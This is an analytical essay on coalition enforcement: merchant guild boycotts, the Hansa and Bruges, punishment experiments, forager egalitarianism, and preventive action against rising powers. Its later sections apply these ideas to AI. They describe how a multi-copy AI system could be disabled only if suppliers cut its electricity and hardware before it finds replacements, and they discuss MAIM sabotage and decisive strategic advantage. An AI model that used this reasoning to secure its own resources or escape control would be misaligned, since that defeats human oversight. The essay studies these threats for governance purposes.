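With 100 merchants, the city would lose more than it gained by cheating one of them if he then stayed away. With 1,000, it would gain 5 and lose almost nothing. Even if ten of his friends stayed away, the city would lose only 2. In this example, a merchant's threat to stay away alone no longer deters the city once there are more than about 857 merchants.

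If the guild can call out everyone, the city risks 20,000. The threat works even if the guild rarely notices abuse. If it has only a one in a thousand chance of discovering that the city cheated one merchant, the expected loss is 20, still four times the gain. In general, let t be the toll and k the cost of protection, both as shares of the value of trade, and let g be the value of a steady future income relative to one year of it (here 4). The collective threat is enough if

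k ≤ g(t − k).

The city must now compare its gain with the profit it makes on an average merchant, not on the last one to arrive.

This also explains why rulers gave foreign merchants the right to organise, which would be strange if guilds only drove up prices. A ruler who wanted more trade needed merchants to believe his promises, and they had more reason to believe them if they could punish him together. A treaty of 1161 between Genoa and a North African ruler lowered the customs duty only from 10% to 8%, but it also guaranteed the merchants' security, and Genoese trade there more than doubled. Genoa and the ruler were political allies, so the merchants may have had other reasons to trust him.

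### Why a guild had to punish its own members

A boycott makes trade more valuable to anyone who breaks it. If only 100 merchants still come, each does business worth 190 instead of 100. The city has good reason to treat them well, because it would gain 9.5 by cheating one and later lose 36.

On these figures, 857 merchants could safely ignore the boycott. The city would then lose only about 2% of its trade, worth roughly 410 in total, but would gain 500 by cheating 100 merchants. With so many merchants still trading, the boycott would deter small abuses but not large ones.

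The model has a solution without enforcement, in which everyone stays away because they expect the city to cheat anyone who comes during a boycott. Greif finds this implausible, since a city desperate for trade would welcome boycott-breakers.

Guilds therefore used their power at home. In England, members of a town's guild often had a monopoly on its retail trade and were exempt from its tolls, so expulsion was expensive. Under Flemish rules of 1240, merchants who ignored a boycott could not sell, lodge or even eat with the others. When the German towns stopped exporting grain to Norway in 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, they posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. A chronicler wrote that the resulting famine forced Norway to make amends.

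von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute this part of the theory. They argue that if guilds used somewhat different strategies, they needed to restrict their membership but not to punish boycott-breakers. The historical cases show that guilds did punish them, which is evidence that the guilds thought it necessary, not proof that it was.

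### How the German towns made Bruges comply

Bruges, in Flanders, was one of the great markets of northern Europe, and in 1252 it granted German merchants extensive privileges. The merchants formed a *Kontor* there, an office with six elected leaders. Bruges repeatedly ignored their privileges, and the German towns responded with three boycotts, each better organised than the last.

| Boycott | Who took part | Result |
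|---|---|---|
| 1280–82 | The Germans and most other foreign merchants | Bruges made a new agreement, then ignored its promises to the Germans |
| 1307–09 | The Germans alone | Bruges kept its agreements, and trade grew for about fifty years |
| 1358–60 | The Hansa, a league of German towns | Bruges granted detailed privileges |

After the boycott of 1280, Bruges respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not those of the Germans. The German Kontor controlled only the merchants who were in Bruges at the time. It could not stop others from coming during a boycott, and it had no power over its members once they went home.

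In 1284 the German towns acquired the power to punish a town that broke a boycott. Merchants from Bremen refused to join the boycott of Norway, and the other towns shut them out of every Kontor. Expelling a town became known as *Verhansung*. By 1307 the Germans could boycott Bruges without help from anyone else.

In 1358 the Hansa threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that broke the boycott. Bruges tried to split the coalition, as Louis XIV did at Nijmegen three centuries later, by offering trading privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which did not belong to the Hansa, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges came to terms two years later.

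These cases fit the theory well, since Bruges behaved better as the Germans became better able to enforce a boycott. But Greif's chapter concentrates on episodes in which conflict led to a change in the merchants' organisation, so it cannot show how often boycotts succeeded. In an earlier case that ended worse, the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised compensation and good treatment, and the Genoese returned, but they were robbed again and many were killed. A later ruler invited Italian merchants back but could not give them the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away and both sides lost the trade.

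The Hansa began as a defensive league, but once it had secured its members' rights, it used its organisation to crush competing groups of traders. A coalition that can exclude abusers can also exclude rivals who have done nothing wrong.

### Why subjects do not always withdraw their support together

Rulers also depend on their subjects for taxes, soldiers and obedience. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats limits on government as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects the limits if he expects enough citizens to resist together when he crosses them. But citizens often disagree about what counts as a violation, and the ruler can exploit their disagreement.

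Suppose a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can take 3 from A, of which 1 is lost. Resisting costs each group 1. If both resist, he fails and loses his office. If only one resists, he succeeds. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| He respects the limits | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| He takes from A and nobody resists | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| He takes from A, gives 1 to B, and nobody resists | 3 | 5 | 9 |
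| He takes from A and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the groups meet the ruler only once, B gets 8 by staying out and 7 by helping A, so it stays out, and A gains nothing by resisting alone. If they face him every year, B has a reason to help, because it may be the next victim and will then need A. The ruler can weaken that reason by giving B a share, which raises its payoff from staying out to 9. If B values the future as the city in the earlier example did, it will then resist only if it expects to be the victim in more than three years out of eight without resistance. A group that expects to remain the favourite will therefore let the ruler continue.

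Weingast applies his theory to the Glorious Revolution in England. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, one of the two main parties, with the support of the other, the Tories. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leaders from both parties invited William III to intervene. James fled after officers in his army deserted him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king must not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent, so that both parties could recognise the same violations in future. But William also brought a Dutch army, so refusal alone did not remove James.

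A shared list of punishable acts matters even if nobody has the authority to enforce it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce rules by withdrawing cooperation, but only if they share a view of what deserves punishment. Some institution must define this for them, with rules that are clear, stable, open and general. A vague norm against coercion would give B an easy excuse to say that the ruler had not really robbed A.

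The subjects who can harm a ruler most by refusing him are those who carry out his orders. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) studies administrators ordered to violate people's rights. Each administrator's response depends on what he expects the others to do, and human rights laws that everyone knows can coordinate those expectations. Publicising such laws can therefore make a government more likely to obey them.

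Laboratory games based on Weingast's model suggest that coordination is difficult without discussion. *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2014) found that repeated play was far from enough to stop leaders from exploiting their subordinates, and that communication between the subordinates was critical. When the game was played only once, leaders did not exploit their subordinates in 7% of cases without communication, and in 25% to 37% of cases when subordinates could discuss resistance but not make binding promises.

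### When the punishers would rather stop

A boycott can also collapse because several parties, possibly including the target, agree to end it. Ali and Liu's *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2026) studies which punishments survive when any group of players can jointly abandon them.

A punishment that hurts all the punishers alike often fails. Suppose two traders each earn 2 a day when they cooperate and 1 a day while they punish each other for a past breach. On any day of the punishment, both would gain by cooperating instead, even if they expected the punishment to resume the next day, so the threat to punish is not credible.

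In Ali and Liu's solution, if several players abandon a punishment together, the others punish just one of them, the "scapegoat", as if she had acted alone. She therefore has no reason to take part, and the group cannot act without her. If the players are patient, can see who did what, and do not have completely identical interests, such schemes can support almost any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold her to if she acted alone.

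One of their examples resembles a boycott. Each month a firm needs ten units of a good, worth $1 each, and either of two suppliers could make all ten at no cost. If the three dealt only once, competition between the suppliers would give the firm the whole $10. With repeated dealing, they can sustain a split of $4 for the firm and $3 for each supplier if each player gives next month's income two-thirds of the weight of this month's.

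Suppose the firm tries to deal with one supplier alone. If the deal gives the firm $4 or more, prices fall to zero permanently. The supplier then gets at most $6 once and nothing afterwards, which is worth an average of $2 a month, so she refuses. If the deal gives the firm less than $4, the others ignore it and the firm loses money.

Secret payments defeat this scheme. The firm can give the supplier the entire $10 this month and then collect $10 every month afterwards. This is worth an average of $3.33 a month to her and $6.67 to the firm, so both do better than before. If outsiders cannot see how a pair divides its money, no other scheme can protect the suppliers' share. The same problem affects wages. When everyone can see what each worker earns, workers can sometimes hold out together for higher pay, though firms can also use that information to hold wages down.

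Bruges offered Cologne trading privileges, which other towns would eventually have noticed. A secret payment would have threatened the boycott more.

Secrecy matters less if the suppliers cannot replace each other. If each could make only five units, the firm and one supplier could earn only $5 by shutting out the other. They already receive $7 together, so neither would gain from a secret deal.

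### When does exclusion cost the target more than it gains?

To measure how much the target depends on the coalition, let V be what the target gets each year from dealing with the coalition and A what it could get each year without it. With p as the chance that the boycott happens and G as the gain from breaking the rule, the deterrence condition becomes

p × g × (V − A) > G.

The coalition's size does not appear, so even a large coalition cannot discipline the target if A is close to V.

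In the example, the city makes 5,000 a year from 1,000 merchants. The table assumes that a breach always brings a boycott. In every row but the last, the city cheats all the merchants of one year's protection.

| Situation | City's gain | City's later loss | Does the boycott deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces the merchants | 5,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Outsiders replace 80% of the trade at once | 5,000 | 4,000 | No |
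| The city replaces all the trade after two years | 5,000 | 7,200 | Yes |
| The city replaces all the trade after one year | 5,000 | 4,000 | No |
| The city seizes all the merchants' goods | 100,000 | 20,000 | No |

Seizure raises G. The city could not gain by taking the goods of 100 merchants, but it could by taking those of 300, so merchants are safer if only a few of them are in the city at once. They are also safer if they keep their organisation and most of their wealth outside the ruler's territory, as the guilds did. A ruler who seizes this year's cloth still needs willing merchants to bring next year's. Workers who cannot leave are in a weaker position, because he may be able to force them to keep working. If he does, he loses only what he spends on compelling them and whatever they can withhold by working badly.

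Substitution raises A. When a ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on Jewish merchants in about 1050, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead. He gave way within a year because they could replace him more easily than he could replace them. Russia, by contrast, weakened the sanctions imposed after 2022 by finding new customers in China and India. The cost to the coalition also matters, because a target hurt by a boycott may still win if it can hold out longer than the coalition.

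Automation lets the target itself replace those who might refuse to deal with it. A city that brought in machines to do the merchants' work before breaking its promises would lose nothing when the merchants left, so their threat to leave would have disappeared before they had a reason to use it. Automation could also remove the check that Dragu and Polborn describe, by replacing administrators who might refuse orders with machines that carry out every one.

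Partial automation may move the power to refuse from workers to suppliers instead of ending it. A target that no longer needs thousands of workers may need a few suppliers of electricity, parts or rare metals even more than before. A small group is easier to organise than a large one, but it is also easier to bribe or coerce, and its members may not care what happens to the workers who have lost their leverage.

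A coalition could try to keep the target dependent on its members by refusing to sell it the means to replace them. But each member would have to turn down a profitable sale long before any violation, and one willing seller might be enough to defeat the effort.

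## Do weaker individuals punish stronger ones in experiments and small societies?

In laboratory games, experimenters can give some players more power to punish than others and count who punishes whom. The stakes are small, but the games allow comparisons that real wars and boycotts don't, since nobody can rerun one with a stronger target or a smaller coalition.

### Unequal punishers in the laboratory

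Many of these experiments use a *public goods game*. Each player in a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common account, which benefits everyone. The group earns most if all contribute, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. In a second stage, players see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce another player's earnings.

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups of four in which one player's punishment did more damage than any other player's. These groups cooperated as much as groups of equals with the same average power to punish. Inequality might have increased cooperation, since the strong player could keep order alone, or reduced it, since a strong player has less to fear from the others and might stop contributing and set a bad example. Strong players contributed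 about as much as weak ones, punished more and earned more.

Because the strong players mostly behaved well, this experiment provides little evidence of what weak players do to a strong one who behaves badly. Players also could not learn who had punished them, so nobody could retaliate.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) let players retaliate. They had 120 people in London play in pairs for 50 rounds. Players earned 1 unit each, worth 6 pence, if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player lost 2 units and the defector earned 3. Each player could then pay 1 unit to punish the other, who lost 1 unit if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Everyone played one game against an equal and one against a player of the other type.

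*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) reports a second experiment by the same team, also with 120 people. This time, players chose how long to cooperate, up to five seconds, and a strong player's punishment reduced the other's payoff by 6 units. The table shows how often a player who had cooperated punished a partner who had defected or, in the second experiment, cooperated for less time.

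| Who punished whom | First experiment | Second experiment | Average fine for defecting, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak punished weak | 25% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Weak punished strong | 31% | 14% | 0.31 |
| Strong punished strong | 39% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Strong punished weak | 59% | 41% | 2.4 |

Weak players sometimes punished strong ones, but the experiments gave conflicting results on whether a partner's strength deterred them. They punished strong partners slightly more often than weak ones in the first experiment and slightly less often in the second.

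The last column shows the chance of punishment times the damage, which is pH in the deterrence condition pH > G. Defecting against a cooperator brought 3 units instead of 1, so the gain G was 2. The average fine exceeded 2 only when strong players punished weak ones. A weak player could not have deterred defection even by punishing it every time.

This calculation leaves out later rounds, in which a cheated partner could stop cooperating. That seems to have mattered more than the fines. In the first experiment, defectors cooperated in the next round 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated and 10% of the time if their partner had also defected. Strong players who had cheated a cooperating weak partner cooperated next time in 59% of cases without punishment and 61% with it, so punishment made little difference. Between two strong players, punishment reduced cooperation after a defection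 from 71% to 22%.

Players cooperated more when their partner was strong. Weak players cooperated in 77% of rounds with strong partners and 70% with weak ones. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of a heavy fine may encourage cooperation even though the fine itself does not. Weak players could also refuse to play a round, and in the first experiment they refused 19% of rounds with strong partners and 12% with weak ones. Refusing protected them from further fines, but it seemed to make a defecting partner less likely to start cooperating.

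In the first experiment, nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, but targets retaliated against strong punishers in more than a fifth of cases. That would make r in the participation condition, b > c + r, smaller for the weak than for the strong. However, the result rests on only 107 opportunities to retaliate, and in the second experiment both weak and strong players retaliated, against both weak and strong partners. The stakes were also small, since one punishment by a strong partner cost 24 pence in the first experiment and 12 pence in the second. Bone and colleagues contrast this with cleaner fish, whose small females never punish the larger males, perhaps because a fight could kill them.

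In pairs, the weaker individual also has no one to help punish the stronger one. Other experiments have found that groups tend to let their strongest member do the punishing, even when it costs that member money. The others then don't have to coordinate, but this leaves no one to punish the strongest member when that member is the offender.

### When the strong are the weak point

*Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show how weak enforcement against the strong can damage cooperation for everyone. The population has two groups, and people who contribute to a public good punish only the non-contributors in the other group. Behaviour with higher payoffs spreads.

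Suppose people meet in random sets of five. Each contribution costs 1, is multiplied by m and is shared equally among all five, so the contributor gets back m/5. A contributor from the strong group fines each non-contributor from the weak group 0.4, while a contributor from the weak group can impose only 0.2. The strong group is 60% of the population, and at first everyone contributes.

A strong person who stops contributing meets on average 1.6 weak people among the four others and pays 0.32 in fines. The strong therefore keep contributing only if m/5 + 0.32 is more than 1, so m must be above 3.4. A weak person who stops meets on average 2.4 strong people and pays 0.96, so the weak keep contributing if m is above 0.2. If both groups could impose fines of 0.3, everyone would keep contributing once m passed 2.6.

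Weak punishers can make up for their small fines if there are enough of them. If the weak are 70% of the population, a strong person who stops contributing loses 0.56 in fines, and the strong contribute as long as m is above 2.2.

Feng and colleagues conclude that cooperation inevitably collapses once punishment becomes unfair, but under their own condition it can survive unequal fines if its benefits are large enough. Their comparison of equal and unequal punishment also lowered one group's fines without raising the other's, so less punishment overall may explain part of the damage. Nikiforakis and colleagues, who kept average power constant, found no damage. Feng and colleagues' model leaves out retaliation, which would make matters worse for the weak.

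### Games in which the strong can destroy the weak

Unlike a fine, a conquest may leave its victim unable to play on. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), two people earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which almost wiped out the other's future earnings and removed any chance of striking back. This resembles the rule in balance-of-power models that the larger side always wins without loss. A balance of power was effective at keeping the peace. Hiding each player's stock of weapons strengthened deterrence, presumably because players who did not know who was ahead could not be sure of being able to strike. Trade that benefited both players made confrontation less likely, but did not necessarily stop them from arming.

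With only two players, nobody can rescue a victim by changing sides. Van Belle (2000), in *Regime change and system stability*, studied changes of government with a seven-player simulation run over the internet, which let him collect a very large number of games. Changes of government increased the threat to players' survival and made the system less likely to stay stable, even though he had designed the simulation to bring out the effects of the system rather than domestic politics.

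In the models, a state's safety depends only on how resources are divided, because every leader reasons alike. Real alliances also depend on what governments expect of one another. The British election that helped split the coalition against Louis XIV changed those expectations without changing anyone's resources.

### How foraging bands deal with a bully

The stakes are much higher in small societies without police or chiefs. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that people in these societies are equal because they actively maintain their equality. Many primates live under a dominant individual, but in what Boehm called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, the rest of the group jointly dominates anyone who tries to take that position.

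Christopher Boehm collected reports from 48 small societies, many of them hunter-gatherers. Their members responded to a bossy person with criticism, ridicule and disobedience. If that failed, they might abandon him, expel him or kill him. The mildest measures took almost no effort or risk. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari mock the meat that a successful hunter brings home, so that he does not begin to think of himself as a chief.

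Killing a dangerous man is far riskier, and bands have found ways to reduce the risk to each participant. Lee's *The !Kung San* (1979) describes how a community finally ambushed a man who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that all shared responsibility and his relatives had no single killer to blame. Boehm noted that bands sometimes got a close relative of the offender to do the killing, which also made revenge less likely. Both customs lower r in the participation condition.

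Boehm searched for reports of people restraining their leaders, so his survey is better evidence of how they do this than of how often they succeed. A bully whom nobody resisted may not appear in it. In *On Human Egalitarianism* (1994), David Erdal and Andrew Whiten argued that much of this behaviour consists of individuals refusing to be dominated, not a group acting together. Separate refusals need less coordination than a joint attack. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow accept that foragers deliberately prevent domination but reject Boehm's assumption that nearly all early humans lived as equals. They point to societies that had rulers in one season and none in another.

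Equality in these societies was also often limited to adult men. Boehm acknowledged that men who would not tolerate a chief might still control their wives and children. A coalition can restrain the strongest and still leave the weakest unprotected, as the powers that defeated Napoleon did when they divided Poland.

### Waiting until enough others are ready

If attacking a bully alone is dangerous, a group needs some way to begin. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) offer a solution in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In their model, people can signal, at a small cost, that they are willing to punish. They act only if the number of signals reaches a threshold, and the cost to each punisher falls as more take part. A few willing punishers in a group that is mostly unwilling therefore lose little, because they never act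 alone. This lets punishment spread even when it starts out rare, which is hard to explain if every punisher acts separately.

In the earlier example of five states, each state that joined in punishing the aggressor would have raised the payoff of each of the five by 8. It would also have lost 15 no matter how many others joined, so no state joined. In a second version, each state that joins loses 90/n², where n is the number of states that join.

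| States joining | Cost to each | Does the last one gain by joining? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | No |
| 2 | 22.5 | No |
| 3 | 10 | No |
| 4 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.6 | Yes |

Joining is ruinous for a state if the others stay out, but worthwhile if three others join. Each state can therefore safely announce that it will act if at least three others will. If all five announce this, all five act, and none has to take a greater risk than the rest.

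The number of states needed depends on the target's strength. If the target is twice as dangerous, so that the cost is 180/n², all five must join. If it is four times as dangerous, each state would lose 14.4 even with all five taking part. Signals can help a strong enough coalition act together, but they cannot make it stronger.

When punishers attack one target from a distance, the risk to each of them can fall with the square of their number. If ten hunters instead of one throw spears at a man, they bring him down in about a tenth of the time, and the harm he does in that time is spread over ten people. Each hunter runs about a hundredth of the risk a lone hunter would. This is Lanchester's square law applied to a single target.

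Sanctions work differently because the target state survives and can retaliate against whichever sender is easiest to hurt. The harm to that sender may not fall as others join. Signals between states are also easier to fake. Far more states condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine than imposed sanctions, so counting votes of condemnation would have greatly overstated the number willing to act.

### What bands have that states and machines lack

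Members of a band differ little in strength. If the strongest man is one and a half times as strong as each of the others, any two of them outmatch him. But the largest states have many times the resources of most others, and dozens of small states together may not equal one large state.

Weapons further reduce the advantage of strength. In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), the anthropologist James Woodburn observed that every Hadza man, in what is now Tanzania, owned weapons that could kill any other man, and might use them on someone asleep or hunting alone. Strength does not protect against this, because everyone has to sleep. Among states, nuclear weapons are the closest equivalent to the Hadza's poisoned arrows, but only nine states have them, and states are guarded day and night.

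Foragers can also move away from a bully, which a country cannot do with its neighbour. Members of a band know one another well enough to judge who would really join an attack.

An AI system running as many copies on computers in several places would have no single body to ambush and would not need to sleep, but it would still need electricity, hardware and network access. If other people or systems controlled these, they might be able to disable it by withdrawing them, provided that enough of them acted before it found replacements.

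## Can a coalition act before a rising agent becomes too strong to punish?

A coalition that can punish an agent today may be unable to do so in a few years. For example, electricity suppliers could shut down an AI system only while it still needed them. Even if the agent sincerely promises not to abuse its future strength, nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong. This gives the others a reason for *preventive action*, which means acting against a rising agent now because it will be harder to resist later.

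### Why a rising state's promises are worth little

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that share a territory. Each year the first state proposes a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently. The first state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so any territory the second state gives up now lowers its chance of winning a later war.

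Suppose two states divide a territory. Holding all of it for a year is worth 1, each state values next year's income at 90% of this year's, and war costs each of them 1. Holding everything forever is therefore worth 10. The states start with half each, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share. By Fearon's formula, the first state can demand another 1% of the territory every year. If the second state fights, it can expect 4, which is half of 10, minus 1 for the cost of war. If it gives way, it can also expect 4, because it keeps 49% this year and can still fight next year at slightly worse odds. So it gives way every year, and within about 50 years it has no territory left.

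If territory had no effect on military strength, the first state would demand 10% once and then stop. The second state's fear of growing weaker makes each concession a tenth as large, but it still makes them. Schelling called taking small slices like this "salami tactics".

How far the process goes depends on how much strength a state gains from extra territory. If each extra 1% of territory raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, the division in this example settles at 70 to 30. If it raises the chance by more than one point, the state that is ahead eventually takes all or nearly all of the territory.

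War breaks out in Fearon's model when a small concession would cause a sudden jump in power. Suppose the first state holds half the territory but already has a 70% chance of winning a war, and any further gain, such as a foothold across a river, would make its victory certain the next year. It expects 6 from war and 5 from the present division, so it will fight unless it gets more. The second state expects 2 from fighting now, but if it gives way it gets at most 0.5 this year and then loses everything, so it fights. Both would do better with a permanent division of 65 to 35, worth 6.5 to the first state and 3.5 to the second, but nothing would make the first state stop at 65.

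Fearon concludes that this kind of war requires both an imbalance between power and possessions and such a jump. The result matters for AI because many people expect a similar jump there, for instance if AI systems became able to improve themselves without human help. But in Fearon's model, the rising state grows only through the other state's concessions. If a state instead grows through its own research, its rivals cannot stop it by refusing to concede anything.

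### How long a coalition can wait

Niou and Ordeshook extend their balance-of-power model to uneven growth, where a coalition may face a state that does not yet hold half of all resources but soon will. They treat preventive war as one of several possible responses.

In their earlier example, A has 120 of 300 units, and the other four states have 180 between them. If A grows by 10% a year and the others by 2%, a coalition may have little time to act. The table gives an illustrative calculation of how soon A could defeat everyone who acts against it.

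| Share of their strength that the others use | Years until A is stronger |
|---|---|
| All of it | 5.4 |
| 90% | 4.0 |
| 75% | 1.6 |
| Two-thirds or less | None, because A is already at least as strong |

A coalition whose deadline is the moment when A passes half of all resources will therefore act too late, unless every member commits all its resources. Each member may also hope that the others will do the fighting.

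Instead of going to war, the four could demand some of A's resources in exchange for peace while they are still stronger. If A handed over 30 units, it would still grow faster than they do, but it would need about 11 years to overtake them instead of five. The four could also copy whatever makes A grow, or refuse to sell it what its growth depends on. Any of them could instead make a private bargain with A, as Savoy did with Louis XIV.

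### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In most of the cases discussed so far, a state became dominant by conquest. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether a country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone. It assumes that growth would speed up as an economy got larger, because AI systems and robots could do research and build more AI systems and robots. The leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading.

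If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares never change. If larger economies grow faster, whichever side has more than half of world output pulls further ahead. The next table illustrates the second case, assuming that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size and that an economy of 60 units grows at first by 6% a year.

| Starting position | Leader's share after 10 years | After 15 years |
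|---|---|---|
| Leader 60, the rest 40 as one economy | 69% | 86% |
| Leader 40, the rest 60 as one economy | 31% | 14% |
| Leader 40, four separate economies of 15 | 49% | 56% |

A leader with 40% of the total falls behind if the others share every advance with one another, but passes half if they don't. In this case, the coalition can keep the leader from passing half without fighting, by pooling its technology early enough.

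The growth assumption is uncertain. Shortages of land, energy or raw materials could slow an economy down as it expanded, and the leader's technology might leak or be stolen, as nuclear secrets were in the 1940s. Economic output is also not the same as military power, and a country with 60% of world output could still be vulnerable to its rivals' nuclear weapons.

If the analysis is right, though, any rule against aggression or coercion has a gap. A country that grows peacefully doesn't break the rule, however large it becomes, and by the time it makes its first threat, it may be too strong to punish.

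### Threatening to sabotage the project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers would preemptively sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened their survival. Because every leading state could do this to the others, none could safely bid for dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

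A state's threatened measures would start with spying on the project and could escalate to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. As a last resort, the state could bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them. The main trigger would be a project in which AI systems did AI research by themselves in a fast feedback loop.

A state that sabotages a rival before the rival has won still has much to protect, whereas nuclear retaliation comes too late to save the state that carries it out. This makes b large in the participation condition, b > c + r, and should make the threat of sabotage easier to believe. In the deterrence condition, pH > qG, sabotage mainly lowers q, the chance that the bid for dominance succeeds.

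Critics doubt that the threat would be as stable as the nuclear one:

- **Detection.** Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals may not be able to tell how close a project is. Data centres are visible from space, but a better algorithm running on the same chips is not. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imagined one.
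- **Red lines.** A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas AI research becomes automated by degrees. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, stress the lack of a clear line, and also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project.
- **Escalation.** In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warn that attacks on data centres could lead to a wider war.
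- **Timing.** If AI systems improved themselves quickly, a state that waited for clear signs might have only weeks to respond. David Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, therefore argues for a red line that comes well before this point.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these problems. It recommends that states tell one another which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that deterrence can work without exact red lines or perfect information, and that the alternatives also have problems. A treaty to limit AI, for example, also needs someone willing to act when a state breaks it.

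The reply on red lines is partly right, since a leader who is unsure how rivals would respond may hold back. But ambiguity also makes it harder for a state to know how to avoid an attack. The reply is weaker on the objection about timing. An earlier red line gives rivals longer to respond, but it also covers many more projects that would never have threatened anyone.

Historical cases give limited support to both answers. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Sabotage by a computer worm had earlier destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but this only delayed the programme. States do take preventive action, but in these cases their opponents were much weaker. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, although the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could foresee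 losing this advantage.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They also describe a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition, as speculative. Gaining one would require the leader to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a tolerable level. But rivals might attack because they believed the leader would gain one, even if they were wrong.

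### Can the leader bind itself?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it led in AI, could reassure its rivals enough to prevent such an attack. Their model has two states, a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It first sends a signal of restraint. The rival then either starts a preventive conflict, which harms both sides, or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to destroy the rival's independence.

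A leader can't show good intentions by spending money. An aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early conflict, because it expects to gain more later. It will therefore pay whatever a restrained leader would pay, so the rival can't tell which kind it faces.

A leader's promise can work only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain. Suppose dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader. If breaking its promise would lose it 30 in reputation, it would still come out 70 ahead. If it would lose 100 or more, it has no reason to break the promise. The rival still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces, but it doesn't need to, because both kinds will keep their word.

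Finding such a large cost is difficult. A dominant state may no longer care what others think of it, and a sum that seems huge today might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The people in charge may also change, or power may change them. Patell and Guest suggest several measures that could be combined:

| Measure | How it would restrain the leader | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems are trained to follow | The systems would refuse to help conquer another state | Developers cannot yet make AI systems follow rules reliably |
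| Giving Congress more control over the use of force | More people would have to agree to an attack | Voters might approve of an attack that benefits their country |
| Keeping many of the leader's AI chips abroad while it uses them remotely | The host country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked | The leader might take them back by force |
| Building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They would be useless for a first strike | Either side might deceive the sensors, or the leader might build other weapons |

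The chips are the most interesting case, because the leader could keep using them until it attacked. To attack without losing them, it would have to strike its rival and the host country at the same moment, which is harder than striking one. But like the other more ambitious measures, this would require a great power to give up some of its sovereignty, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to that now.

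Restraint looks more practical if rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the leader would gain one or abuse it. The leader then only has to reduce their fear enough that they don't attack. Rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance for only a few years.

### Sharing technology so that the laggard can still race

A leader could also give its rivals something they would lose if they tried to overtake it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states doing risky research. Every discovery is useful, and at some unknown point one discovery will be a "transformative" AI that decides the contest. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

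In the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes permanently. The laggard gets useful technology for free, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

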